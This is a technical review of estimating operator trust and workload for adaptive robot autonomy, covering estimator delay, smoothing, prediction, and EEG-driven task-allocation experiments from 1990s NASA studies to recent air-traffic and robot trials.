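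A Beta estimator without forgetting responds less and less to new evidence. Suppose each success or failure adds 1 to its total. With a success total of 6 and a failure total of 4, the estimate is 0.6, and one more failure lowers it to 6/11, or 0.545. With totals of 60 and 40, the estimate is also 0.6, but one more failure lowers it only to 60/101, or 0.594.

The lag therefore grows during a session. If the success rate suddenly falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after N attempts, the expected estimate after another m attempts is

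(0.6N + 0.3m) / (N + m)

The estimate reaches the halfway point of 0.45 when m equals N. If attempts come at a steady rate, the estimate takes another 10 minutes to move halfway when performance drops after 10 minutes, and another hour when it drops after an hour. In the inspection robot's model, the operator's trust moves halfway in 42 seconds.

Guo and Yang chose this behaviour because people's trust tends to stabilise as they get to know a robot. But their drones' reliability stayed constant, and the long memory is reasonable only under that assumption. A robot that changes its share of the work also changes how often it succeeds. New ratings help because the program refits its weights and starting totals whenever one arrives, but refitting can make the estimate jump. A robot that acted directly on the estimate would change its autonomy just as suddenly.

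The usual fix is to multiply both totals by a forgetting factor slightly below 1, say 0.9, before adding the latest result. Their sum then levels off at 10, and the estimate gets halfway to a new success rate in about seven attempts, no matter how long the session has lasted. If successes and failures have equal weight, this is exactly an exponential filter applied to them.

*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that updates a Beta estimate of trust during each task instead of after it. A robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle in 20 steps. A program that had learned from human demonstrations scored each step, and a score above a fitted threshold counted as a success. During one successful task, the estimate fell from 16% to below 10% by the tenth step, then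 rose to 21% by the end.

Over five tasks, the average error at the end of the task was 4.6 percentage points when the program updated its trust estimate at every step and 12.3 when it updated once per task. The advantage came from the three tasks that followed the two successes. The experiment had only one participant, who rated trust only after each task, so nobody knows whether the participant's trust dipped halfway through or only the program's estimate did.

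The method includes a discount factor for old evidence, but the published formula does not shrink the totals, because it carries over the most recent total at full weight and adds discounted copies of earlier ones. This fits a limitation that Dagdanov and colleagues report: the estimator becomes more confident with every step. Updating 20 times per task could therefore make the estimate respond quickly at first but become slow to respond sooner than it would with less frequent updates.

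### From an old reading to the present

Smoothing can only add to the delay in a trust estimate. To remove the effect of a delay, the program has to estimate trust at the time the operator produced the reading, then use the trust model to predict current trust from that estimate. Engineers call this delay compensation.

Suppose the inspection robot receives a trust reading of 0.70 that is 30 seconds old. According to its log, it drove 70% of the route for the first 20 of those seconds, which earns a trust level of 0.3. It then drove 50% for 10 seconds, which earns 0.9. Over the first 20 seconds, trust should have fallen to

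0.3 + (0.70 − 0.3) × e^(−20/60) = 0.587

Over the next 10 seconds, it should have risen to

0.9 + (0.587 − 0.9) × e^(−10/60) = 0.635

A robot that treated the old reading as current would take 70% of the route again. A robot that uses the prediction takes about 63%, close to its resting share. If the model is exactly right and nothing unexpected happens, the delay drops out of the equation and trust returns smoothly to 0.6.

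The calculation needs a time stamp on each reading and a record of the robot's performance since that reading. It also needs either an unsmoothed reading or a correction for the filter, because a 30-second average does not describe trust at any single moment.

Prediction tolerates a surprisingly large error in the trust time constant. Suppose the program assumes 60 seconds and the operator's real value is τ. With a K of 3 and a delay of 30 seconds, disturbances follow e^(st) with

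(τs + 1)(60s + 4) + 1.82(60 − τ)s e^(−30s) = 0

The second term is too small for swings to grow as long as τ is above about 8.5 seconds. Without prediction, an operator with a time constant of 20 seconds would have a critical delay of only 14 seconds, so the robot's swings would grow, but they die out even with the wrong prediction.

That result assumes the robot can judge its own driving. Suppose it logs metres covered instead of scrapes, so that each extra tenth of the route appears to raise trust by 0.3 when it actually lowers it by 0.3. The model then predicts high trust whenever the robot has been doing too much. At a delay of 30 seconds the swings grow, whereas they would have died out if the robot had used the old readings directly.

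### A wrong model after a failure

Even when the loop is stable, a wrong model can give bad advice just after the robot has failed. Suppose a scrape lowers the operator's trust to 0.40. The robot retreats to easy stretches, where it earns a trust level of 0.9, and 30 seconds later it receives the reading of 0.40. Its model has a time constant of 60 seconds, so it predicts that trust has recovered to

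0.9 − 0.5 × e^(−30/60) = 0.60

The robot takes back its usual share. But this operator loses trust quickly and regains it with a time constant of 240 seconds, so trust is actually 0.46. The prediction is off by 0.14, while the old reading would have been off by only 0.06.

If the robot did not detect the scrape, the prediction would not help. The robot's log would show normal driving, so the model would predict steady trust until the first low reading arrived.

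A model with separate settings for good and bad performance would reduce the first problem. Williams and colleagues built such a model with six modes, based on whether performance is above or below a threshold and whether trust is low, moderate or high. The modes for low and high trust keep the prediction within the scale. When there isn't enough data on one operator, Williams and colleagues suggest using the settings of a group of similar people, which would help only if the program put the operator in the right group.

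The right settings may also change over time. In *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, drivers' trust changed differently in two sessions a week apart, although the analysis suggested that a single, more flexible model could cover both.

### An estimator that can detect its own errors

Jeevanandam and Jain's set-based estimator for automated driving offers a way to detect a wrong model. It keeps a region of possible values, rather than a single estimate, for whichever of trust, perceived risk and workload influence a driver's use of the automation. Every second, it projects the region forward using that driver's own model and enlarges it by the largest error the model made in training. It then removes values that don't fit the driver's recent choices between automation and manual driving, or the driver's rating when there is one.

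If nothing remains, at least one assumption must be wrong. The program then widens the region and refits the model when the next rating arrives. This happened twice for one driver, and the second refit produced much wider bounds. Each ordinary update took less than a tenth of a second, while fitting the model took 6 to 10 seconds.

For 11 of the 14 drivers with published results, the region overlapped with at least 75% of the ratings in the second half of the drive. Percentages such as 75 and 80 suggest only four or five ratings per driver, so one miss changes the percentage considerably. A larger region is also more likely to overlap with a rating. The overlap was 100% both for a driver whose region covered 0.4% of the possible values and for one whose region covered 38%.

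The same program forecast whether drivers would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later, so it tests fairly directly whether prediction can remedy delay. The score is the chance that a moment when the automation was on received a higher forecast than one when it was off, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Seconds ahead | Model without new readings | Particle filter | Set-based estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
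| 15 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 45 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 60 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

(The particle filter tracks 1,000 guesses about the driver's state and gives more weight to those that fit the readings.)

Updating the model with recent readings clearly helped. Oddly, forecasts were better further ahead. Jeevanandam and Jain attribute this to the accumulated record of the driver's choices, though forecasts over different distances may also have covered slightly different parts of the drive. The forecasting formula assumes the construction zones along the route are known, so a real car would need this information in advance. Scores varied widely between drivers. The estimator has not yet controlled a car's behaviour.

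### Combining ratings with faster signals

Trust ratings are fairly accurate but rare, while gaze and skin conductance can be measured often but are ambiguous. A Kalman filter can combine them, weighting each by the inverse of its error variance.

Suppose the inspection robot's operator gives a rating of 0.50 with an error of 0.05, while a gaze-based estimate gives 0.70 with an error of 0.2. Their weights are 400 and 25, so gaze contributes 6% and the combined estimate is 0.51. After 45 seconds without a new rating, trust may have changed, so suppose the variance of the old rating grows by 0.0004 a second, which raises its error to 0.14. If gaze still gives 0.70, it now contributes 34%, and the combined estimate is 0.57. The program relies more on gaze when it lacks a recent rating, and a new rating reduces gaze's influence again.

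The weights are calculated as if errors were independent, but errors in the gaze-based estimate are not independent when the operator is tired. The operator's ratings can partly correct for this. Each time the operator gives a rating, the program compares it with the gaze-based estimate for the same moment and gradually subtracts any persistent difference. If the gaze-based estimate were 0.1 too low all afternoon, a few ratings would reveal it, but they would not reveal an error that occurs only during handovers unless the robot sometimes asked for a rating then.

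The signals also arrive with different delays. A skin response might reach the program 10 seconds after the event, and a rating might take 20 seconds to give. The program should store the last minute or so of readings, insert each new one at the time it describes, and recalculate the estimate from there. Otherwise an accurate rating from before a scrape could arrive late and cancel a correct warning from a faster sensor.

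### Acting less on an uncertain estimate

A robot can respond cautiously if its trust estimator also outputs the uncertainty of the estimate. The table-clearing robot built by Chen and colleagues used a probability for each of seven levels of trust and chose moves by their expected results across all seven. In one run, it left the wine glass until the fifth move, when high trust had become probable. A version that ignored trust started with the glass, and its wary partner intervened.

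A simpler rule shrinks the response directly. Suppose the operator's trust usually stays within about 0.1 of its resting level, and the estimate also has an error of 0.1. If the estimate is 0.70, the best guess is only halfway between 0.60 and 0.70, because

0.1² / (0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.5

Acting on that best guess effectively halves the steepness of the allocation rule, so K falls to 1.5 and the critical delay rises to 123 seconds. If averaging nine readings reduces the error to 0.033, the factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises K to 2.7 and lowers the critical delay to 47 seconds. The more accurate estimate lets the robot respond to smaller changes in trust but reduces the delay it can tolerate.

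This rule works badly after a failure. A sudden scrape makes trust harder to predict, so uncertainty rises and the rule moves the robot's share back towards its usual 60% of the route, when the operator probably wants it to do less. A designer could let uncertainty limit only increases in autonomy, so that the robot could still give up work promptly. But noise would then lower the robot's share more easily than raise it, and on average the robot would do less than the operator's trust allowed.

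The reported uncertainty also has to be accurate. Suppose a Beta estimator without forgetting records 100 attempts with a success rate of 0.6, then 100 with a success rate of 0.3. Its estimate is 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.035. If the operator's trust has already fallen to 0.3, the estimate is wrong by more than four times its stated uncertainty. The robot would keep acting on the estimate as the stated uncertainty shrank, unless the program discounted old attempts or widened the uncertainty when a new rating was far from the estimate.

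## What experiments with people in the loop show

Researchers do not appear to have varied the delay or noise of a trust estimate and measured how a robot's autonomy changed. The closest evidence comes from systems that sensed engagement or workload, not trust. Much of it dates from a NASA-funded research programme in the 1990s, in which a computer used people's EEG to switch a task between manual and automatic control.

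Engagement here means roughly how alert and involved someone is. It can be high when trust is low, since an operator may watch a robot closely because they distrust it. But these systems had the same kind of loop as the inspection robot. When the engagement index rose, the computer took over the task. The person then had less to do, which was supposed to lower their engagement and the index with it.

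### Oscillation as a sign of success

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995) compared indices that combined brain-wave bands in different ways, to find which best reflected engagement. EEG power in the beta band (13 to 22 cycles a second) tends to rise when people are alert, while power in the slower alpha and theta bands tends to fall.

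Pope and colleagues tested the indices by using them to switch the task between automated and manual modes under two opposite rules. The corrective rule automated the task when the index rose and handed it back to the person when the index fell. The reinforcing rule did the reverse. If an index followed engagement, the corrective rule should produce short, regular swings between the modes, and the reinforcing rule should produce longer, more variable stays in each mode. If the index was unrelated to engagement, reversing the rule should make no difference.

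A valid index was expected to produce regular oscillation. This would be a fault in an inspection robot, but in this experiment it was evidence that the loop had closed. The index that performed best was beta power divided by the sum of alpha and theta power, though the test had only six participants.

Reversing the rule also distinguishes feedback from noise, because noise alone would switch the task equally often under both rules. If a robot's autonomy depends on estimated trust, the reversed rule would give the robot more control when its operator distrusts it, so an engineer could try it only in a simulator.

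Freeman (1995), in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance*, repeated the experiment with 36 people. They used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, except in automatic mode, when the computer did it. The computer averaged the EEG index over 40 seconds, updated it every 2 seconds and chose the mode based on whether the index was rising or falling. Each person worked for three 16-minute trials, and this rule reversed every four minutes.

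Twelve people used each of three indices. With the best index, beta/(alpha + theta), the corrective rule produced more switches than the reinforcing rule in all three trials. The other two indices showed no consistent pattern, and if anything the reinforcing rule produced more switches. The result for the best index lasted through 48 minutes of practice, so it was not just a reaction to an unfamiliar system.

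People also tracked slightly better under the corrective rule, with an average error of 11.07 compared with 12.03. Because of technical problems, Freeman had tracking data for only 18 of the participants. The improvement did not differ significantly between the indices, although only one of them had clearly produced more switching. More frequent switching may therefore not explain the improvement, but six people per index are too few to be sure.

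### A noisy slope

Averaging over 40 seconds sounds like heavy smoothing, but it did little for a rule based on the slope. Suppose the computer compared each average with the one before, as later descriptions of the system suggest. With a reading every 2 seconds, two successive averages share 19 of their 20 readings. The difference between them is

(newest reading − reading from 40 seconds earlier) / 20

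The slope is positive whenever the newest reading is higher than the one that just dropped out, and the other 19 readings don't affect its sign. If engagement stayed constant and the readings had independent errors, the mode would change at about half of all updates, or once every 4 seconds.

Real EEG readings are not fully independent, so the actual switching was probably slower. But a designer who based a robot's autonomy on whether trust was rising or falling would still have the same problem. A longer window would steady the trust estimate but would not make the direction of change more reliable.

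Later experimenters also objected that, when the system used the slope, a small rise in a drowsy person's index would hand the task to the computer, even though the person was still far less engaged than usual. The next version of the system therefore compared the index with the person's own average during a baseline recording.

### Absolute levels and replayed schedules

In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (2001), Prinzel, Pope and colleagues tested this version with a 20-second window, again updated every 2 seconds. In 16 minutes, the computer switched the task's mode an average of 68.9 times under the corrective rule, or about once every 14 seconds, and 50.8 times under the reinforcing rule, or about once every 19 seconds.

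The higher figure looks like a feedback oscillation, but noise alone could explain it. Suppose a person's engagement stays exactly at baseline and the ten readings in each window have independent errors. Two successive averages then have a correlation of 0.9, and the chance that they fall on opposite sides of the baseline is

arccos(0.9) / π ≈ 0.14

With 480 updates in 16 minutes, that gives 69 switches. Real readings are correlated, so the close match is partly luck, but it means the number of switches under the corrective rule is not evidence of a regular oscillation.

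The difference between the two rules is better evidence of a loop, since each person worked under both. A reinforcing rule pushes the index away from baseline, so noise carries it across the baseline less often. But the loop was probably weak. Under the corrective rule, the index averaged 3.2 to 3.7 points higher in automatic mode than in manual mode, depending on which of the report's figures one uses. Under the reinforcing rule, it was 3.8 or 3.9 points higher in manual mode.

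Most of that gap follows from the rules, because the computer picked the mode based on whether the index was high or low. If doing the task by hand had raised engagement strongly, the gap should have been much wider under the reinforcing rule than under the corrective one.

Prinzel and colleagues also tested whether people benefited from switches timed to their own brain activity or simply from frequent switching. Twelve people used the EEG-driven system. Another twelve, the yoked controls, each received the exact schedule of switches that someone in the first group had experienced. The last twelve received a random schedule with the same average number of switches. The figures below combine both rules.

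| Schedule | Tracking error | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the person's own EEG | 8.55 | 63.7 |
| Replayed from someone else's session | 11.06 | 88.0 |
| Random | 10.45 | 88.5 |

The advantage came mainly from the corrective rule. People whose own EEG controlled the task under that rule tracked better and reported less workload than people in any other condition.

Replayed schedules rule out several simpler explanations, such as the length of the manual stretches. People with a replayed schedule had stretches of the same length but still did worse. Length could otherwise have mattered because, if the computer leaves the marker near the target when it hands over, every manual stretch begins with a small error. Shorter stretches would then lower the average error even if nobody tracked any better.

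We cannot tell from a replayed schedule why the original switches happened when they did. To find out, Prinzel and colleagues would also have had to log the switches that the second group's own EEG would have triggered, but they counted switches only in the EEG-driven group. We also cannot tell from replay whether a shorter or longer window would have worked better, because the replayed switches keep the timing that the original delay produced.

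### Replications with weaker results

Later experiments found less benefit from timing the switches to the person. Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, had people watch for slightly taller lines among pairs flashed on a screen. The corrective rule sped up the display when engagement was low and slowed it down when engagement was high. By the end of 40 minutes, people under that rule detected targets better than people under the reinforcing rule. But those who received a replay of the corrective schedule did about as well as those whose own EEG had generated it.

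Freeman suggested that the changes in pace might themselves have kept people suitably alert. The operator of a trust-gated robot might similarly benefit from occasional turns at the controls, whatever their level of trust at the time.

The vigilance system also had a neutral band. While the 20-second average stayed within 0.4 standard deviations of baseline, the display ran at 20 events a minute. Above the band it slowed to 6, and below the band it sped up to 60. The band made each change smaller than a direct jump from 6 to 60. But the pace changed and changed back at the same threshold, so an average hovering at the edge of the band could still change the pace at every update.

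In Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues' *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, people tracked a marker while managing fuel tanks and watching for faults. The 18 people with the EEG-driven system and the 18 with replayed schedules did not differ significantly in workload or in performance on any of the three tasks. People with a complacent attitude towards automation did recall their instruments less well under a replayed schedule, but not when their own EEG controlled the switching.

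The computer performed the tracking task for an average of 10 seconds at a time, but the window was 20 seconds long. At the end of a typical automatic stretch, half the data in the window came from before the stretch began, so the program's assessment of each mode was based partly on the person's response to the previous one. An inspection robot's trust estimate would have the same problem if the robot changed mode faster than its window refilled.

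In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, which did not use EEG, people could press the space bar to hand the tracking over for 10 seconds. Their workload was higher than that of people who received the same switches without choosing them. Those who pressed more often also tracked worse, perhaps because switching distracted them or because those who were struggling asked for more help. Letting the operator choose the level of autonomy would avoid errors in the trust estimate, but it would add to the operator's work.

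The benefit of automatic allocation may also depend on how busy people are. *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) reports that in a 1997 study, automatic allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high.

### Switching on a fixed schedule

Prinzel and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest frequent switching is not always harmful, which complicates the case against a robot whose autonomy oscillates. In both, a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control on fixed cycles of 15, 30 or 60 seconds, regardless of the person's state.

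In the first, by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in 1995, six pilots tracked best with the 15-second cycle, and their workload did not differ significantly between cycles. In the second, by Hadley and colleagues in 1998, nine people also tracked best with the 15-second cycle but found it more work. Soon after each switch, their brains' responses to occasional tones were smaller and slower, which suggests that they had less attention to spare. They seem to have tracked better by trying harder, and neither experiment shows how long people could keep that up.

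The shorter cycles are about as fast as those of the two-mode inspection robot with a delay of 5 to 10 seconds. But the participants were steering a marker on a screen and could take it over at once. The inspection robot's handovers take longer, because its operator has to work out where the robot is and what it was about to do. The participants' control also switched on a fixed, predictable schedule, while an operator may not know why a robot has just given back the controls.

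### Air traffic controllers

More recent experiments have tested similar loops on realistic work. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) describes an experiment with 12 trainee air traffic controllers in Toulouse. When workload estimated from EEG rose above a threshold, the radar display hid aircraft that were not relevant to the trainee's sector and showed only critical alarms. The full display returned when the estimate fell below the threshold again.

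The program analysed 2-second stretches of EEG eight times a second and averaged the results over 30 seconds. The researchers chose the 30-second window with controllers and human-factors specialists, as a compromise between following workload closely and having the display switch at an acceptable rate. They did not test other window lengths.

With the adaptive display, estimated workload was lower in the hard part of the exercise and trainees responded faster overall, but their own workload ratings did not differ significantly. The display simplified itself more often in the hard five minutes than in the easy five, which the researchers took as a sign that it was responding correctly.

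Counting activations is a poor way to check this, because the count would be one if the display simplified itself and stayed that way for the whole hard period, but many if it flickered around the threshold. Even with constant traffic, the two-mode model gives a full cycle of about a minute if workload changed slowly compared with the 16-second average age of the data and the threshold lay midway between the levels workload approached under the two displays. That would produce roughly five activations in the hard period. To distinguish a useful response from an oscillation, the researchers would need to report how long each activation lasted.

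*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* (2019) addressed the opposite problem, a controller with too little to do. Fourteen professionals supervised a highly automated simulation for 45 minutes. The system gave them back some of the work if their EEG had mostly shown low vigilance over the past five minutes, and returned to full automation if it had mostly shown high vigilance.

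Controllers spent 39% of the session in a low-vigilance state with this system and 60% without it. They also looked at new aircraft sooner with it. The researchers noted that changing the automation at random might also have helped, though probably less, but they did not test this. Some of the improvement could have come from giving bored controllers any task at all.

The EEG score used a 30-second average, but the system acted on it only once every five minutes. The data were on average two and a half minutes old when the system made a decision, and it then held that decision for another five minutes. A 45-minute session allowed at most eight changes. If each period of manual work restored vigilance and each automated period lowered it, the system could have switched between the two every five minutes. The published curve averages all 14 controllers, so swings that started at different times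 in different people would largely cancel out.

Recent work has not filled the gap. *CLAd-VR* (2025) describes a virtual-reality trainer for machining that adapts to the trainee's EEG, but its designers have not yet run controlled user studies. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026) assesses an assembly worker's workload from video and suggests that a robot might slow down or change its handovers in response, but treats that adaptation as a separate, later step.

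Some alternation is also deliberate. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes a system that passes tasks to the robot when a worker's fatigue exceeds a safe limit and returns them once the worker has recovered. This slow cycle of work and rest would become a problem only if the worker had to change tasks too often to get any rest.

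### Has anyone varied the window?

In 1995, Freeman listed three settings that researchers still had to test: the length of the averaging window, the time between updates and the size of change needed to trigger a switch. None of the experiments above compared two window lengths while holding the other settings constant. The NASA system's designers shortened its window from 40 to 20 seconds, but they also replaced the slope with an absolute level, so either change could explain any difference in switching. Prinzel and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Hadley and colleagues for the absolute-level system, not for a comparison of windows.

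The table gives the experimenters' settings. The average age covers only the window and the wait for the next decision, not the time a person's brain activity takes to respond to a new mode.

| Experiment | Window | Time between decisions | Average age of data in use | What the experimenters reported about switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman, tracking | 40 s | 2 s | 21 s | Number of switches |
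| Prinzel and colleagues | 20 s | 2 s | 11 s | Number of switches |
| Freeman, vigilance | 20 s | 2 s | 11 s | Effects of each pace, but no count of changes |
| Bailey and colleagues | 20 s | 2 s | 11 s | Average automatic stretch |
| Trainee controllers, 2016 | 30 s | 0.125 s | 16 s | Activations in easy and hard periods |
| Professional controllers, 2019 | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min | Time at low vigilance, but no count of changes |

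Comparing rows reveals little about the effect of delay, because the tasks, people and switching rules also differ. A direct test would use two windows, say 10 and 40 seconds, with the same people in random order, keeping the task and threshold the same. Because the shorter window would also let more noise through, the experimenters would need a third condition that keeps the short window but waits an extra 15 seconds before acting. This would make the estimate as old as the long window's without reducing its noise.

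### Robots that adapted to estimated trust

Two of the systems already introduced did use trust with people present. The first is the table-clearing robot built by Chen and colleagues. In one experiment, 201 people watched videos of it online and chose whether to step in. In another, 20 people worked beside the real arm and could press a button to stop it. About half of each group were given the robot that used trust in its planning, and the rest were given a version that ignored trust and started with the wine glass.

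Teams with the trust-planning robot scored higher in both experiments, and people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in person. But the two robots also took the objects in different orders, so a robot that always started with the bottles, without estimating trust, might have done just as well. A replayed schedule would have tested this by giving some participants the sequence of objects that the robot had chosen for someone else.

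The program updated its trust estimate once per object, so it made five updates in a session. Chen and colleagues measured scores, interventions and reported trust, but not oscillation, which they had hardly any chance of seeing. The robot always succeeded in these two experiments, so no failures lowered people's trust. It also could not return to an earlier level of autonomy, because every object left the table for good.

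Among in-person participants, an early success raised trust more than a later one, especially when the object was risky to drop. If that also holds for the inspection robot, a loop gain measured in the first few minutes would be too high for the rest of the shift. A designer who used it would be more cautious about delay than necessary, which is safer than being too lax.

### Trust from a stream of commands

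The second system is the simulated search-and-rescue team built by Li and Zhang. Their method for estimating trust, relational event modelling, treats each message between the person and the two robots as an event with a rate that depends on the circumstances:

rate = λ₀ × e^(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

Here λ₀ is a base rate. The S terms describe the situation, such as how often this person has sent this kind of message, whether the robot has just sent one, and how much the person trusts the robot. Each θ is the strength of one influence. During practice, participants worked with one robot at an autonomy level of 0.9 and another at 0.1, then rated their trust in each. The program used those sessions to learn, for example, whether a particular person asks for fewer status reports when they trust a robot.

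During the task, the estimator infers trust from the operator's messages. Suppose an operator asks for a status report on average once a minute at high trust and three times a minute at low trust. The probability of a minute without a request is e^(−1), or 0.37, at high trust and e^(−3), or 0.05, at low trust. If both levels were equally likely beforehand, a silent minute raises the probability of high trust to 0.88. Silence is therefore evidence of high trust, which is useful when the operator is far away and the robot has no other signal.

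Li and Zhang do not say how long the program collects messages before each update, so the delay is unknown. Their published formula also starts each update from the previous result without allowing for any change in trust between updates, so old evidence never fades, as in a Beta estimator without forgetting.

After ten minutes without a question, the program in the example would assign high trust a probability of almost 1. If the operator then lost trust and asked three questions a minute, the program would take about 15 minutes to rate low trust as more likely. Restarting the estimate for each trial would limit this delay in a short game, but not during a factory shift.

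Each of the 16 participants used both the adaptive robots and robots whose autonomy was fixed at a level based on the trust ratings the participant gave after practice. With the adaptive robots, participants completed nearly every mission without an explosion and sent fewer commands. All 16 preferred the adaptive robots, although two still wanted a way to override or switch them off. The adaptive robots' attempts to repair trust may account for some of the benefit.

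Li and Zhang write that the adaptive robots gradually built up trust and could then keep working at high autonomy. That sounds more like an upward drift from reinforcing feedback than an oscillation, but they did not publish how autonomy changed during a mission. The program had to calculate a trust estimate and an autonomy level at every update, so if the researchers kept those values, they could check for oscillation without recruiting new participants.
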